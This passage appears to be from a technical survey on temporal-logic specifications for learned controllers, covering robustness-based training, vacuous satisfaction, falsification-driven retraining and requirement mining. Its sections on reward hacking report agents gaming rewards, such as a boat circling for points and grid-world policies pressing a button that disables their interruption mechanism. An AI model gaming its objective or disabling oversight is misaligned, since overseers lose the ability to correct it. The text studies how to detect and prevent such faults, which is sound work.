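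Chalupa and colleagues also defined a robustness score for the logic. After one disturbance in their example, the signal keeps oscillating. Even in the calmest 8-unit window it ranges from 1.75 to 3.0, so the best constant is 2.375. The signal deviates from this constant by up to 0.625, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. A falsification search could use this score as guidance, although Chalupa and colleagues built their program to monitor running systems. Mandrioli and colleagues define only whether an S2TL formula is true or false, which gives a search much less guidance.

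An engineer can work around these limits by having the simulator compute a new signal, such as the range of the speed over the last 8 seconds, and writing an ordinary STL formula about it. This works for both the lurching car and the settling signal, and robustness can still be computed. The larger problem is that people tend to write the requirements that their language makes easy, so a specification in plain STL will usually contain more constraints on values than on shapes.

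### Arguing that nothing is missing

Engineers use two main methods to look for missing requirements. In a hazard analysis, they list the accidents they want to prevent, work back to the situations that could lead to them, and write a requirement that rules out each situation. In the other method, they go through a library of standard control requirements and ask which ones apply.

Mandrioli and colleagues combine two such libraries, one from the car industry and one from aerospace, into ten classes. The libraries overlap heavily, which suggests that they cover the usual forms of control requirement. Six of the classes are especially useful for the gap-keeping car because they concern the shape of a signal.

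| Class | Question for the gap-keeping car |
|---|---|
| Spike | May the acceleration command jump suddenly? |
| Oscillation | May the speed rise and fall repeatedly? |
| Steady-state error | How far may the speed stay from the driver's chosen speed on an open road? |
| Rise time | How quickly must the car approach a new chosen speed? |
| Overshoot | By how much may it exceed that speed? |
| Settling time | How soon must it stay close to that speed? |

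Someone who worked through this table would have found both the lurching car and the parked one. But a library lists forms of requirements, and the engineer still has to choose the signals. For Warsaw, the "timed relation" class, another of the ten, would have prompted a formula about how soon the reversers must deploy, but it would not have settled whether the antecedent should refer to the shock absorbers or to the runway.

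Learned controllers need these lists more than conventional ones do. An engineer who designs a conventional controller builds in smooth responses without writing them down, and can often see from the design how the controller will behave. A neural network has such properties only if training happened to produce them. The advice that reversed when the measured angle jumped is a likely example of a network that lacks smoothness, since the aircraft's actual position had hardly changed.

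A sceptic can object that nobody can prove such a list complete. The proof would need a full statement of everything that people would reject, and that statement would already be the complete specification. This is correct, but engineers can still check that a specification is complete relative to the hazards they have listed:

1. Write the hazard as a formula, such as eventually(0, 20) gap ≤ 0.
2. Join it by "and" to all the formulas in the specification and to a description of how the vehicles can move.
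3. Ask a solver whether any signal satisfies the combination. If one does, the specification permits the hazard, and the signal shows how.

The gap-keeping formula on its own fails this check. If a hazard refers directly to the simulated signals, the engineer can add a formula such as "always gap > 0", which makes the check trivial. The check is more useful for a specification that covers only the controller's inputs and outputs, like the ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks.

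Teuber and colleagues go further and derive such a specification from the hazard. They start with simple rules for a car that is following another. The car may brake fully at any time, but it may hold its speed relative to the lead car or choose another acceleration only under certain conditions on the gap and the relative speed. They prove that a car obeying these rules never hits the car in front, however long the trip lasts. A program then turns the rules into a formula about the network's inputs and outputs, and a solver checks the network against it. If the formula holds, the proof also covers the network. When they applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, they proved some scenarios safe without a time limit and mapped the unsafe regions in others.

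The guarantee covers one hazard and one model of the world. In the car example the lead car drives at constant speed, so the proof does not apply if that car brakes. The parked car would also pass, because the proof does not require it to keep up with the lead car.

Christensen and colleagues achieve a different kind of relative completeness for simplified collision-avoidance networks. They compare the network with the lookup table at every point of the table's grid and store the table's advice wherever the two disagree, so the combined system matches the table exactly on the grid. The table is in effect the specification, and it prescribes an answer at every grid point. If the table gives bad advice, the combined system reproduces it.

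Checking against listed hazards is still worthwhile, because a list of hazards is much shorter than a set of formulas, and pilots or drivers can judge it without learning temporal logic. They can also look at traces that passed. The lurching car satisfies all three gap-keeping formulas, but anyone who sees a plot of its speed will object. Programs can also infer candidate requirements, written as formulas, from recordings of good driving.

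## Controllers trained on the formula they are tested against

An engineer can use the same formula to train a controller and to test it. Training adjusts a neural network until the formula's robustness is high, and a falsification campaign then searches for inputs that make it low. Any mistake in the formula affects both steps. Training also rewards avoiding the formula's antecedent, which can be easier than learning the response.

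### Robustness as a loss and as a reward

Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train networks to steer a vehicle past obstacles. They minimise a loss, averaged over random starting states and obstacle positions:

L = average of ( −ρ + γ × total control cost )

Here ρ is the robustness of the trace and γ sets how much the control cost matters. If W stands for the network's weights and η for the step size, a basic training step is:

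W ← W − η × (gradient of L with respect to W)

To see what such a step does to the gap-keeping formula, suppose a controller has a single trainable number d, the distance it keeps behind a lead car that drives steadily at 15 metres per second. The controlled car then drives at 15 as well, and the robustness is the larger of d − 20 and 10 − 15 = −5. At d = 18 the robustness is −2, a violation. Each extra metre of distance raises it by 1, so without a control cost the gradient of the loss is −1. With η = 0.5, the step is:

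d ← 18 − 0.5 × (−1) = 18.5

After five steps d is 20.5 and the formula holds. Training has only moved the car back, because the larger of the two numbers came from the gap. The controller has not learned to slow down when it comes too close, and further training will keep moving the car back unless another term in the loss opposes it.

This method needs a differentiable model of the plant, but reinforcement learning with robustness as the reward does not. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared maximising the average robustness with maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. In two simulated robot navigation tasks, maximising robustness gave better results on both measures.

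*Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the reward can come at every step or once, at the end of a simulation. Either way, robustness depends on earlier parts of the trace, so the learner has to keep track of the past. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) replace the full history with an automaton as a compact memory. They report higher robustness and more frequent satisfaction than with robustness-based rewards.

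### Keeping the antecedent false

Two policies for the gap-keeping car show how the incentive works. Both follow a lead car that slows from 25 to about 7 metres per second, as in the second invented trace, which the braking policy produces. The fixed-speed policy slows to 12 metres per second in the first 3 seconds and stays there, whatever the lead car does. The score at each moment is the larger of the gap minus 20 and 10 minus the lowest speed in the next 3 seconds.

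| Time (s) | Braking: gap | Braking: speed | Braking: score | Fixed speed: gap | Fixed speed: speed | Fixed speed: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 25 | **20** |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 59.5 | 12 | 39.5 |
| 6 | 32 | 22 | 12 | 86 | 12 | 66 |
| 9 | 22 | 15 | **2** | 95.5 | 12 | 75.5 |
| 12 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 89 | 12 | 69 |
| 15 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 74.5 | 12 | 54.5 |
| 18 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 59.5 | 12 | 39.5 |

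The braking policy has a robustness of 2 and the fixed-speed policy 20. No policy can score more than 20 from this starting position, because the score at time zero is 20. Training on robustness alone would therefore favour the fixed-speed policy, which ignores the vehicle in front. If the fixed-speed car and the vehicle in front kept their speeds after the trace ended, they would collide at about the 30th second.

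The advantage does not depend on this particular lead car. The response margin is 10 minus a speed, so it is at most 10, when the car is stationary. A trace in which the gap ever falls below 20 metres therefore scores at most 10, however well the controller responds. A car that always stays more than 30 metres behind scores more than 10 without ever responding.

The earlier progress requirement, that a car more than 50 metres behind exceed 15 metres per second within 5 seconds, can rule out the fixed-speed policy, which scores −3 on it. But a controller can still score well by avoiding short distances within the range that the two formulas allow. The cautious controller from the discussion of vacuous passes keeps the gap to the same lead car between 31 and 40 metres. It satisfies the progress requirement and scores 11 on the gap-keeping formula, without any practice at short distances.

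### Formula errors that training hides

A conventional controller and a formula are two separate attempts to express what people want, so a mistake in one can show up as a conflict between them. For example, falsification tests on an ordinary gearbox would soon expose the misplaced time window in Dokhanchi and colleagues' formula, which forbids every shift from second gear to first.

A gearbox controller trained on that formula would learn not to shift from second gear to first. Falsification would then find no violation, so the engineer would not see the counterexample that could have exposed the error.

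Training also preserves errors in the other direction. Under the mistaken limit "speed < 15" from the discussion of coverage, the late-braking trace scores 2, the same score the competent driver got on the correct formula. Training that stops once every trace passes would accept this behaviour. A stronger search would accept it too, because it minimises the same score, which training has already made positive. The campaign can still show whether the network satisfies the formula on inputs not used in training, but it cannot show whether the formula is correct.

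### Robustness ignores everything but the worst moment

The fixed-speed car's score of 20 comes entirely from time zero. The score would be the same however the car accelerated or braked afterwards, as long as the gap stayed at 40 metres or more. Training therefore does not favour a smooth drive over a rough one.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call a related effect the shadowing problem. When several conditions must hold together, improving one raises the robustness only if it alone had the lowest margin. Five margins of 1 give a robustness of 1, and so does a set with one margin of 1 and five of 10. An alternative score based on a geometric mean gives 1 for the first set and about 7.3 for the second.

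They also prove a limit on every such alternative. Three properties are desirable in a score for "and":

- It is positive if every part is positive and negative if any part is negative.
- It returns ρ if every part equals ρ.
- It changes smoothly as the parts change.

No score has all three properties. If one part is 0 and the other is positive, the score must be 0 because it has to change sign there. So if both parts start at 0, raising only one leaves the score at 0. A smooth score would then also have zero slope at that point when both parts rise together, but the second property requires it to rise by as much as they do.

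Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a score that is smooth except where two or more parts of the formula tie for the lowest margin, and it sped up learning in their simulations. Such a score rewards improvement at more than one moment, but only in quantities that appear in the formula. It would still not penalise abrupt changes of speed if the formula has no condition on them.

### Retraining on counterexamples

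Engineers can also feed the results of a falsification campaign back into training. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) trains a controller using a search for starting states and environments with negative robustness. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such a loop works for a simulated ship that must give way to another.

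The rule is a request-response formula. If the ships have been on a collision course for a minute in a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter, the controlled ship must turn by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds, and the danger must pass soon afterwards. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a starting position, and let a search algorithm steer the other ship so that the controlled ship breaks the rule. The other ship must obey its own rules, and the search may run up to 320 simulations.
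2. Add the scenario to a pool of the 1,024 most recent ones.
3. Train the controller on scenarios drawn at random from the pool.

The search uses the two scores of Ferrère and colleagues, first to find a scenario that triggers the rule and then to reduce the response margin. In training, the controller receives a fixed penalty for each violation, rather than one based on the robustness value, along with rewards for approaching and reaching a goal.

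Müller and colleagues trained ten controllers on random scenarios and ten with each of three search algorithms, then tested all of them on the same 10,000 random scenarios.

| Result | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule satisfied, including vacuous passes | 95.7% | 96.3% to 96.6% |
| Rule triggered | 21.0% | 33.1% to 37.6% |
| Rule satisfied when triggered | 78.3% | 89.2% to 90.0% |
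| Goal reached | 75.1% | 44.3% to 46.7% |

The first row hardly changes, because most of the passes were vacuous. When the rule applied, retraining cut the violation rate from about 22% to 10%. On harder scenarios taken from the training pools, the controllers trained on random scenarios satisfied the rule in 35.9% of the cases where it applied, and the others did so in at least 71.7%. The retrained controllers may have trained on some of these scenarios, so the random scenarios give a fairer comparison.

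The last row shows the limit of the method. The retrained ships reached their goal much less often, even though they were still rewarded for reaching it. Some of the drop may come from obeying the rule, since a ship that turns away takes longer to arrive, and Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two aims. But the search looked only for violations of the rule, so a ship's failure to arrive never led it to generate a scenario.

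The search looks for traces with negative robustness, not for traces that satisfy the formula but that people would still object to, so the retraining loop can remove only behaviour that violates the formula. The gap-keeping car that lurches, or one that brakes correctly and then hits a stationary vehicle, would pass every round of retraining.

### Trained on temporal logic

The clearest measurements of avoidance come from small grid worlds rather than continuous control. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) trained policies to cross a frozen lake. The formula requires the agent to reach the goal, avoid holes and, if it ever steps on an "act" square, visit a "reset" square later. Two eight-move routes satisfy the formula. One visits both squares, and the other avoids "act", so it satisfies the reset clause vacuously.

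When training rewarded only satisfying the formula, 44 of 50 runs produced policies whose reset clause was vacuous more often than in comparable policies. The average difference was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When training also rewarded progress towards satisfying the formula, the reset clause was vacuous less often, with an average difference of −0.17. All the policies had about the same success rate and task reward, so the usual summary figures would not have distinguished them.

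Avoidance was more common here, although both routes earn the full reward. One possible reason is that a learner exploring at random has more ways to fail once it has stepped on "act".

A controller may avoid triggering a formula's requirement even if it was not trained on that formula. In a simulated taxi task, a policy that enters a maintenance zone must then visit a certain location. Every policy avoided the zone, including those whose reward did not depend on the formula. There were only five runs per reward, but the result shows why an engineer needs to compare against controllers trained without the formula before blaming the training objective.

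Bacchiani proves that deleting the clause, retraining and comparing the results can mislead. A policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula also satisfies the shortened one, so it is optimal for both, and any difference may depend on which of several equally good policies the training happened to reach. A valid comparison needs objectives that no single policy can satisfy at once. Bacchiani trained one group to visit the "act" square and another to avoid it, and every run learned its own objective.

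These experiments used exact calculations on finite grids and formulas without real-valued signals. They show that training can produce vacuous policies, but not how often this happens when car or robot controllers are trained on STL robustness.

### Trained on an ordinary reward

Most learned controllers have a hand-designed reward, and cases of such rewards going wrong are older and more varied. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing agent that circled to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Pan and others later sorted these faults into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Roughly, these are rewards that give their parts the wrong importance, measure the wrong quantity, or measure the right quantity in too few situations, respectively.

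*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports several cases from one simulated humanoid robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the reward contained no term for the waist joint, the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit for 100% of steps. This policy still logged a higher reward than the corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and fell in fewer cases (2.8% against 5.3%).

The robot also crept forward when told to stand still. Its reward for matching the commanded speed barely fell for small errors and was still 0.85 out of 1 at a drift of 0.2 metres per second. Adding a penalty proportional to the drift reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

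In a third case, a robot had to lift one leg. A program made the task harder whenever the tracking error, averaged over the joints and over time, was below 0.25 radians. The average was 0.06 to 0.07, so the program raised the difficulty seven times and never held it back. But the robot kept both feet on the ground, and the lifting hip missed its target by about 1.03 radians. The robot would have scored −0.78 on an STL formula that limited the hip's error to 0.25 radians at every moment. Scoring the worst moment helps here because an average can hide the complete failure of one joint.

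Changing the reward did not solve this. The robot could not hold the target pose because its centre of mass lay 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot. Seven changes to the training failed before Bora corrected the pose. The evidence comes from one researcher and one continuous line of training, so it shows how such failures can happen but not how often they do.

In other cases, researchers measure the effect of a flaw they chose in advance. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot received a large bonus for hard contact with the ground while moving fast, to imitate a faulty sensor. It scored lower on the original reward than a robot trained without the bonus.

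Bacchiani also used a published grid world in which pressing a button disables the mechanism for interrupting the agent. The task reward favours pressing the button, and 47 of 50 policies trained on that reward did so. None of the 100 policies trained on the formula that forbids pressing it did. A temporal-logic objective can therefore prevent reward exploitation if it covers the relevant behaviour.

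### How well the remedies work

One proposed remedy is to reward only non-vacuous satisfaction. For the gap-keeping car, the reward could be the smallest response margin over the moments when the gap is below 20 metres, or zero if there are no such moments. The braking policy would then receive 3 and the fixed-speed policy 0, which reverses their ranking. But a car would get a higher reward by creating small gaps on purpose. One that parks 15 metres behind a stationary car would receive 10. Müller and colleagues warn that ships should neither persistently avoid encounters nor provoke them.

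None of the experiments described here tests such a reward. There is better evidence for changing the scenarios, which Bacchiani also recommends for policies that satisfy a clause vacuously. Training, like testing, can start with the cars 18 metres apart, so that only slowing down in time gives a positive score. In the ship experiment, training on scenarios chosen to trigger the rule improved the response.

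Another remedy is to hold some requirements out of training and use them only for testing. Bacchiani in effect did this with the policies trained on the task reward, and the formula about the button exposed the fault in 47 of the 50. That grid world was built to show this fault, so the result shows that a held-out formula can expose a fault, but not how often one would find an unexpected fault. The ships' goal-reaching rate served as a similar check, because the search for counterexamples did not use it.

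A controller never trained to keep up with traffic will probably fail a held-out progress requirement, which tells the engineer little. A more useful requirement to hold out is one that good training should satisfy anyway, such as correct braking after another car cuts in. A held-out formula is no longer independent evidence once an engineer retrains the controller in response to it. If the same person wrote all the formulas, the held-out ones may also reflect the same misconceptions as the rest.

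People can also watch a sample of traces. This works best for behavior the controller repeats, and anyone shown the humanoid would probably notice its waist turned 45 degrees at every step. It works poorly for rare failures. If one drive in 20 is bad, a person who watches 20 random drives has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones.

There is little direct evidence about human judges. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects faulty rewards using preferences between whole trajectories, including in a traffic simulation. But a program generated the preferences from the true reward, because expert labels would have cost too much. The experiments show what accurate judgements could achieve, but they don't test whether people judge accurately.

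People could use automatic detectors to choose which traces to watch. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports that on 15,247 training episodes, detectors found about 82% of reward hacking cases, and about 78% of their alarms were correct. Someone who watched only the flagged episodes would therefore miss nearly one case in five.

The sampled traces should also come from the controller as it will run after training. Training adds random noise to the actions so that the learner explores. In Bora's experiments, a measure of foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target during training because the noise tipped the foot onto its toe. Without the noise, the policy did not lift the foot at all.

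## Mining requirements from simulations and demonstrations

All the formulas so far contain thresholds and time limits that a person chose, but engineers often do not know what these numbers should be. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) report in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* that the goals they encountered in the car industry included "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle", and that systems built on old code normally have no written requirements. Requirement mining infers the missing numbers, and sometimes the whole formula, from traces.

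### Formulas with unknown numbers

Parametric STL is STL with parameters in place of some of the numbers. A parameter can stand for a threshold or for a limit of a time window. If the engineer leaves the 3-second response time open, the gap-keeping formula becomes:

always(0, 20) (gap < 20 implies eventually(0, τ) speed < 10)

With τ = 3 this is the original formula. With τ = 60 almost any car satisfies it, so Jin and colleagues look for tight values. A value is tight if every trace satisfies the formula, but some trace violates it when the value changes by a small amount that the engineer chooses. For τ, the program takes every moment in the first 20 seconds when the gap is below 20 metres, measures how long the car then takes to get below 10 metres per second, and keeps the longest time across all the traces.

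Maximising robustness would not find tight values, because the loosest formula has the highest robustness. A car that reaches 100 miles per hour satisfies a limit of 200 by a large margin, but an engineer learns almost nothing about the car from that limit.

### Propose, falsify, repeat

A tight value describes only the traces behind it, and the next simulation may break it. Jin and colleagues therefore combine the fitting with a falsification search, a method they first published in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2013):

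1. Find tight parameter values for the traces collected so far.
2. Search for a trace that violates the resulting formula.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the collection and go back to step 1. Otherwise return the formula.

Suppose an engineer mines τ for the gap-keeping car, again with one sample every 3 seconds. The collection starts with the early-braking drive, in which the speed is already 8 metres per second when the gap first falls below 20 metres.

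| Round | Tight τ | Violating drive found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | The last-moment drive. At 12 seconds the gap is 17 metres and the speed 13, and the speed is below 10 only at 15 seconds. |
| 2 | 3 s | A new drive. At 12 seconds the gap is 18 metres and the speed 15. The speed is 12 at 15 seconds and 9 at 18 seconds. |
| 3 | 6 s | None |

The program returns a response time of 6 seconds. The original requirement allowed 3, and the new drive violates it, but the program had no access to that requirement.

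Before fitting a parameter, Jin and colleagues' program tries both ends of the range that the engineer permits. If even the loosest value fails, it reports that no value fits, as it would for the first of the invented gap-keeping traces, in which the car settles at 12 metres per second and never gets below 10. If even the strictest value holds, the program warns that the result may not be tight. A drive in which the gap never falls below 20 metres satisfies the formula for every τ, so a collection of such drives would produce τ = 0 and this warning. The warning makes a vacuous campaign easier to notice than it is in ordinary falsification.

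Software engineers use a similar loop. In *Adversarial Specification Mining*, Kang and Lo (2021) generate tests to try to refute the rules mined from a program's behaviour, because ordinary tests miss uncommon ways of using the program.

### Why the fitting step is cheap

A formula is monotonic in a parameter if moving the parameter in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. A car that slows down within 3 seconds also does so within 4, so the gap-keeping formula is monotonic in τ. It is also monotonic in its two thresholds, because raising the speed limit makes it easier to satisfy and raising the gap threshold makes it harder.

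Monotonicity allows binary search. To find τ between 0 and 10 seconds to the nearest 0.1, a program can test the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. This takes seven tests, compared with about 100 on a grid. If all three parameters are unknown, with 100 possible values each, a grid has a million combinations, while binary search on one parameter after another needs about 21 tests. Each test evaluates the formula on stored traces and requires no new simulation.

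No algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is monotonic. However, the solver Jin and colleagues used took at most 0.13 seconds to check each of four example formulas, three of which were monotonic. Their method can also mine requirements from non-monotonic formulas, but less efficiently.

When a formula has several parameters, it usually has many tight combinations of values, and the order of the search determines which one the program returns. In a model of a petrol engine's fuel control, Jin and colleagues mined how quickly the air-fuel ratio settles after a throttle change and how close to its target it then stays. When they prioritized closeness, the ratio settled within 0.005 of its target after 1.405 seconds. When they prioritized time, it settled within 0.0075 after 1.244 seconds. Both results are correct, and an engineer has to decide whether closeness or time matters more.

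### A transmission and a diesel engine

Jin and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated automatic transmission. Their falsification search starts from random inputs and improves each one step by step. The table lists the number of starting points for each result.

| Unknown | Mined value | Starting points | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest speed and engine speed, one input parameter | 155.5 mph and 4857 rpm | 1 | 120 |
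| the same, four input parameters | 155.5 mph and 4857 rpm | 10 | 2,362 |
| shortest time to reach 100 mph | 12.2 s | 2 | 340 |
| shortest stay in second gear | 1.05 s | 5 | 77 |
| the same | 0.137 s | 100 | 243 |
| the same | 0.059 s | 1,000 | 1,246 |

The top speed is easy to find because the car reaches it at full throttle. The shortest stay in second gear is much harder to find because the whole-number gear signal again gives the search little guidance. Stopping after 77 simulations would have given a minimum stay about 18 times longer than the one the larger search found. A weak search makes the system look better than it is, and the true minimum may be even shorter than 0.059 seconds. The 0.059-second stay occurred while the car was shifting up from first gear to third. Jin and colleagues also looked for short stays in which the car returned to the gear it came from, which would be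 clearly undesirable, and found none.

Their industrial test used a prototype controller for the air supply of a diesel engine, in a model with more than 4,000 blocks. The inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed, and the output was the intake manifold pressure, which the controller should keep near a reference value. They first mined the largest overshoot after a step in the fuel rate. After 7,000 simulations and 13 hours, the search had refuted seven candidates and failed to refute the eighth.

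They then mined the settling time with this formula, in which both τ and the allowed error are unknown:

always(τ, end) |pressure error| < allowed error

The designers wanted the shortest settling time τ that kept the error within 10% of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, τ was almost at the end of the simulation and the error was still above the tolerance. The search had found an input that made the pressure oscillate without settling, so the formula could hold only if "always" covered almost none of the simulation. The designers had not expected this behaviour and confirmed it was a bug, which the team traced to a wrong value in a lookup table.

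The designers corrected the fault and simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. Mining the settling time again took 18 rounds and about 9 hours, and the worst case no longer contained the oscillation.

An ordinary falsification campaign could probably have found the same bug if someone had first specified a settling time and a tolerance. Mining needed only the form of the requirement and a rough idea of an acceptable result to expose this serious fault. This is one bug in one model, though, and Jin and colleagues did not compare mining with other ways of looking for it.

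### Learning the form of the formula

Mining parameters requires a person to supply the form of the formula, so it cannot add a missing requirement to a specification if nobody has proposed that requirement's form. Jin and colleagues took their forms from discussions with designers and from standard tests in control engineering, such as overshoot and settling time. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) distinguishes methods that fit the parameters of a fixed formula from those that search for the formula and its parameters together.

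Methods that search for the whole formula usually start from labelled traces. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025), each signal is labelled 1 if it shows desired behaviour and −1 if not, and the program searches for an STL formula that explains the labels. One such program, TLINet, is a neural network whose layers correspond to the parts of a formula. As *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) explains, its first layer compares signals with thresholds, and later layers apply "always" or "eventually" over a time window and join the results with "and" or "or". Ordinary neural-network training adjusts the thresholds, the windows, and the probabilities of choosing one operator over another, so the trained network can be read as a formula.

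*Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) mined formulas for four datasets of signals, including human movements, robot failures and a train's cruise control. On each dataset, the best formula from several training runs classified every test signal correctly and contained at most three operators and comparisons in total. The zero error rate is therefore not an average across runs.

Such a formula describes how two sets of traces differ, which may be much less than people require. The gap-keeping formula has five nodes ("always", "implies", "eventually" and two comparisons), so none of those best formulas could have expressed it. If all the undesired drives in a collection ended in a crash, "always gap > 0" would separate them perfectly from the good ones, so a learner that prefers short formulas would not add that a car should slow down when it gets close.

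The recorded traces may also be wrong, for example because a sensor failed. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) group each recorded trace with every trace that differs from it in at most a fixed number of true-or-false values, and require the formula to agree with at least one trace in each group. They report that this produces formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods do. The engineer has to know roughly how many values could be wrong, because allowing for more errors makes more formulas fit.

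One way to test a mined formula is to build a controller from it. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) did this for ToyText, a set of small standard reinforcement learning tasks. The controllers achieved perfect accuracy on configurations not used in mining, and the miner needed far fewer samples than methods that learned from traces alone. The formulas must therefore have captured what mattered for success in these tasks, which are far simpler than driving.

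### Mining the conditions under which a controller works

A requirement can also stay fixed while a program mines an assumption about the inputs. For the gap-keeping car, the assumption might be that the lead car never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) describes a tool for this called EPIcuRus:

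1. Check whether the requirement holds for all inputs or fails for all of them. In either case there is no assumption to mine.
2. Generate tests, aiming for some that pass and some that fail.
3. Learn an assumption under which the system is likely to pass.
4. Use a model checker to test whether the system always meets the requirement under this assumption. If not, go back to step 2.

*On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) uses a decision tree to learn an assumption about the inputs by splitting them into ranges, and uses the most promising ranges to choose the next tests. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) uses parametric STL, which can also describe how an input changes over time.

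A mined assumption is useful because engineers can compare it with real-world data. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) states that a guarantee applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold there. If traffic recordings show lead cars braking at 7 metres per second squared, the controller's good results under gentler braking do not cover those situations.

However, vacuous passes can distort the result. A program given only "pass" and "fail" labels could return "the lead car hardly slows" as the assumption, because the car behind then satisfies the requirement without having to brake. An engineer can avoid this by counting a drive as a pass only if the gap fell below 20 metres.

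The model-checking step may also be infeasible for a large neural network in a closed loop. An engineer could instead run a falsification campaign restricted to the mined assumption, but the assumption would then be supported by tests rather than proof.

### The circularity objection

In *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues raise an objection to requirement mining on one of their slides, asking whether engineers aren't supposed to check a design against its requirements. A formula mined from a controller describes what the controller does, including its faults. If the gap-keeping car sometimes takes 6 seconds to slow down, the mined formula allows 6 seconds.

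Testing the same car against that formula proves very little, and it cannot show whether 6 seconds is acceptable. The mining loop stops only when its search finds no violation, so a test campaign with the same search and budget would mostly repeat the last round. A stronger search might find a drive with a 7-second wait, but this would show only that the first search was too weak, as with the stay in second gear.

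Jin and colleagues argue that a formula that survives extensive simulation is probably close to the actual requirement. That is reasonable if "requirement" means the strongest formula of that form that the system satisfies, but it does not follow if the word means what people want the system to do.

The answer is more convincing for an old controller than for a new one. If a transmission has been on the road for ten years without complaints, its usual behaviour is some evidence of what drivers accept. A newly trained network has no such record, and its behaviour may come from an accident of training, as with the humanoid robot that learned to walk with its waist turned.

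The objection does not apply to the diesel experiment because the 10% tolerance and the expectation that the pressure would settle came from people rather than from the model. The mined values were informative because they conflicted with these. Every defensible use of mining likewise involves comparing the mined formula with something other than the system that produced it.

### Review by an engineer

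*Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* calls mined formulas "de facto" specifications. Engineers are supposed to refine them into real requirements, then use those on later versions of the design. This refinement is essential because it is when a person can reject a formula that describes a fault.

Reviewing one number in a familiar formula is probably easier than judging a whole formula, which people do badly. Anyone who drives can understand "the car takes up to 6 seconds to slow down." But a reviewer with no figure in mind may accept 6 seconds because it is the value they were shown. Writing down an acceptable range before mining starts would reduce this risk.

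The mining program can also attach the drive that determined the value. Here it would be the new drive from round 2, in which the car travels at 12 metres per second only 15 metres behind the lead car. A reviewer can then judge the behaviour directly.

### Comparison between controllers

Jin and colleagues suggest mining a requirement from one version of a controller and checking other versions against it. This suits learned controllers, which often replace a conventional one. Suppose mining gives a response time of 3 seconds for the old cruise controller. The engineer then searches for a drive on which the network violates the formula with τ = 3. On such a drive, the network responds more slowly than the old controller did in any test. The network may still perform better overall, so the engineer needs to investigate the violation before calling it a fault.

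The comparison is reliable only if the mining search was thorough. If the search missed the old controller's slowest drives, the mined limit is too strict, and the network will seem worse than the old controller. Mining both controllers with the same inputs and budget is fairer, though the search may still work better on one controller.

If many implementations of the same function exist, each can be compared with the others instead of with a single predecessor. *Path-Based Function Embedding and its Application to Specification Mining* (2018) mined rules from Linux code, some of them shared by several drivers. One rule, about error handling in the GFS2 file system, exposed two unknown bugs, and the Linux developers accepted the correction. An engineer could similarly train a network several times from different random starting points, mine the same formula from each copy and examine any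 outlier. But faults that come from the reward or the training data would probably appear in every copy and go unnoticed.

Programs can also mine a formula that distinguishes desirable policies from undesirable ones. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) does this for two groups of policies trained by reinforcement learning. It models each policy and its environment as a finite Markov chain. The program tries temporal-logic formulas in order of size, calculates how likely each policy is to satisfy them, and looks for a probability threshold that separates the two groups. In an example with an office robot, the formula requires the robot to bring coffee to the office and to avoid a decoration, each with probability at least 0.9.

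They report that the method found short formulas describing the differences between trained policies and between variants of a communication protocol. However, the method needs a finite model. For a neural network that steers a car, an engineer would first have to build an approximate one, and the formula might then describe errors in the approximation.

### Mining from trusted demonstrations

Traces can also come from a trusted source, such as experienced drivers. The mined formula then describes how they drive, so testing the network against it is no longer circular.

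The main disadvantage of demonstrations is that they rule out the falsification step, because nobody can ask a driver for thousands of drives chosen to break a formula. The tight value of τ is then the longest wait in a small sample. Suppose the demonstrations and one further drive by the same drivers come from the same range of situations, and no two waits are equal. The further drive is equally likely to have the longest wait, the second longest and so on, so after N demonstrations it exceeds the mined limit with probability 1/(N + 1). With 19 demonstrations this is 5%, so the formula would reject about one good drive in 20. An engineer who wants fewer false alarms has to collect more drives or loosen the limit.

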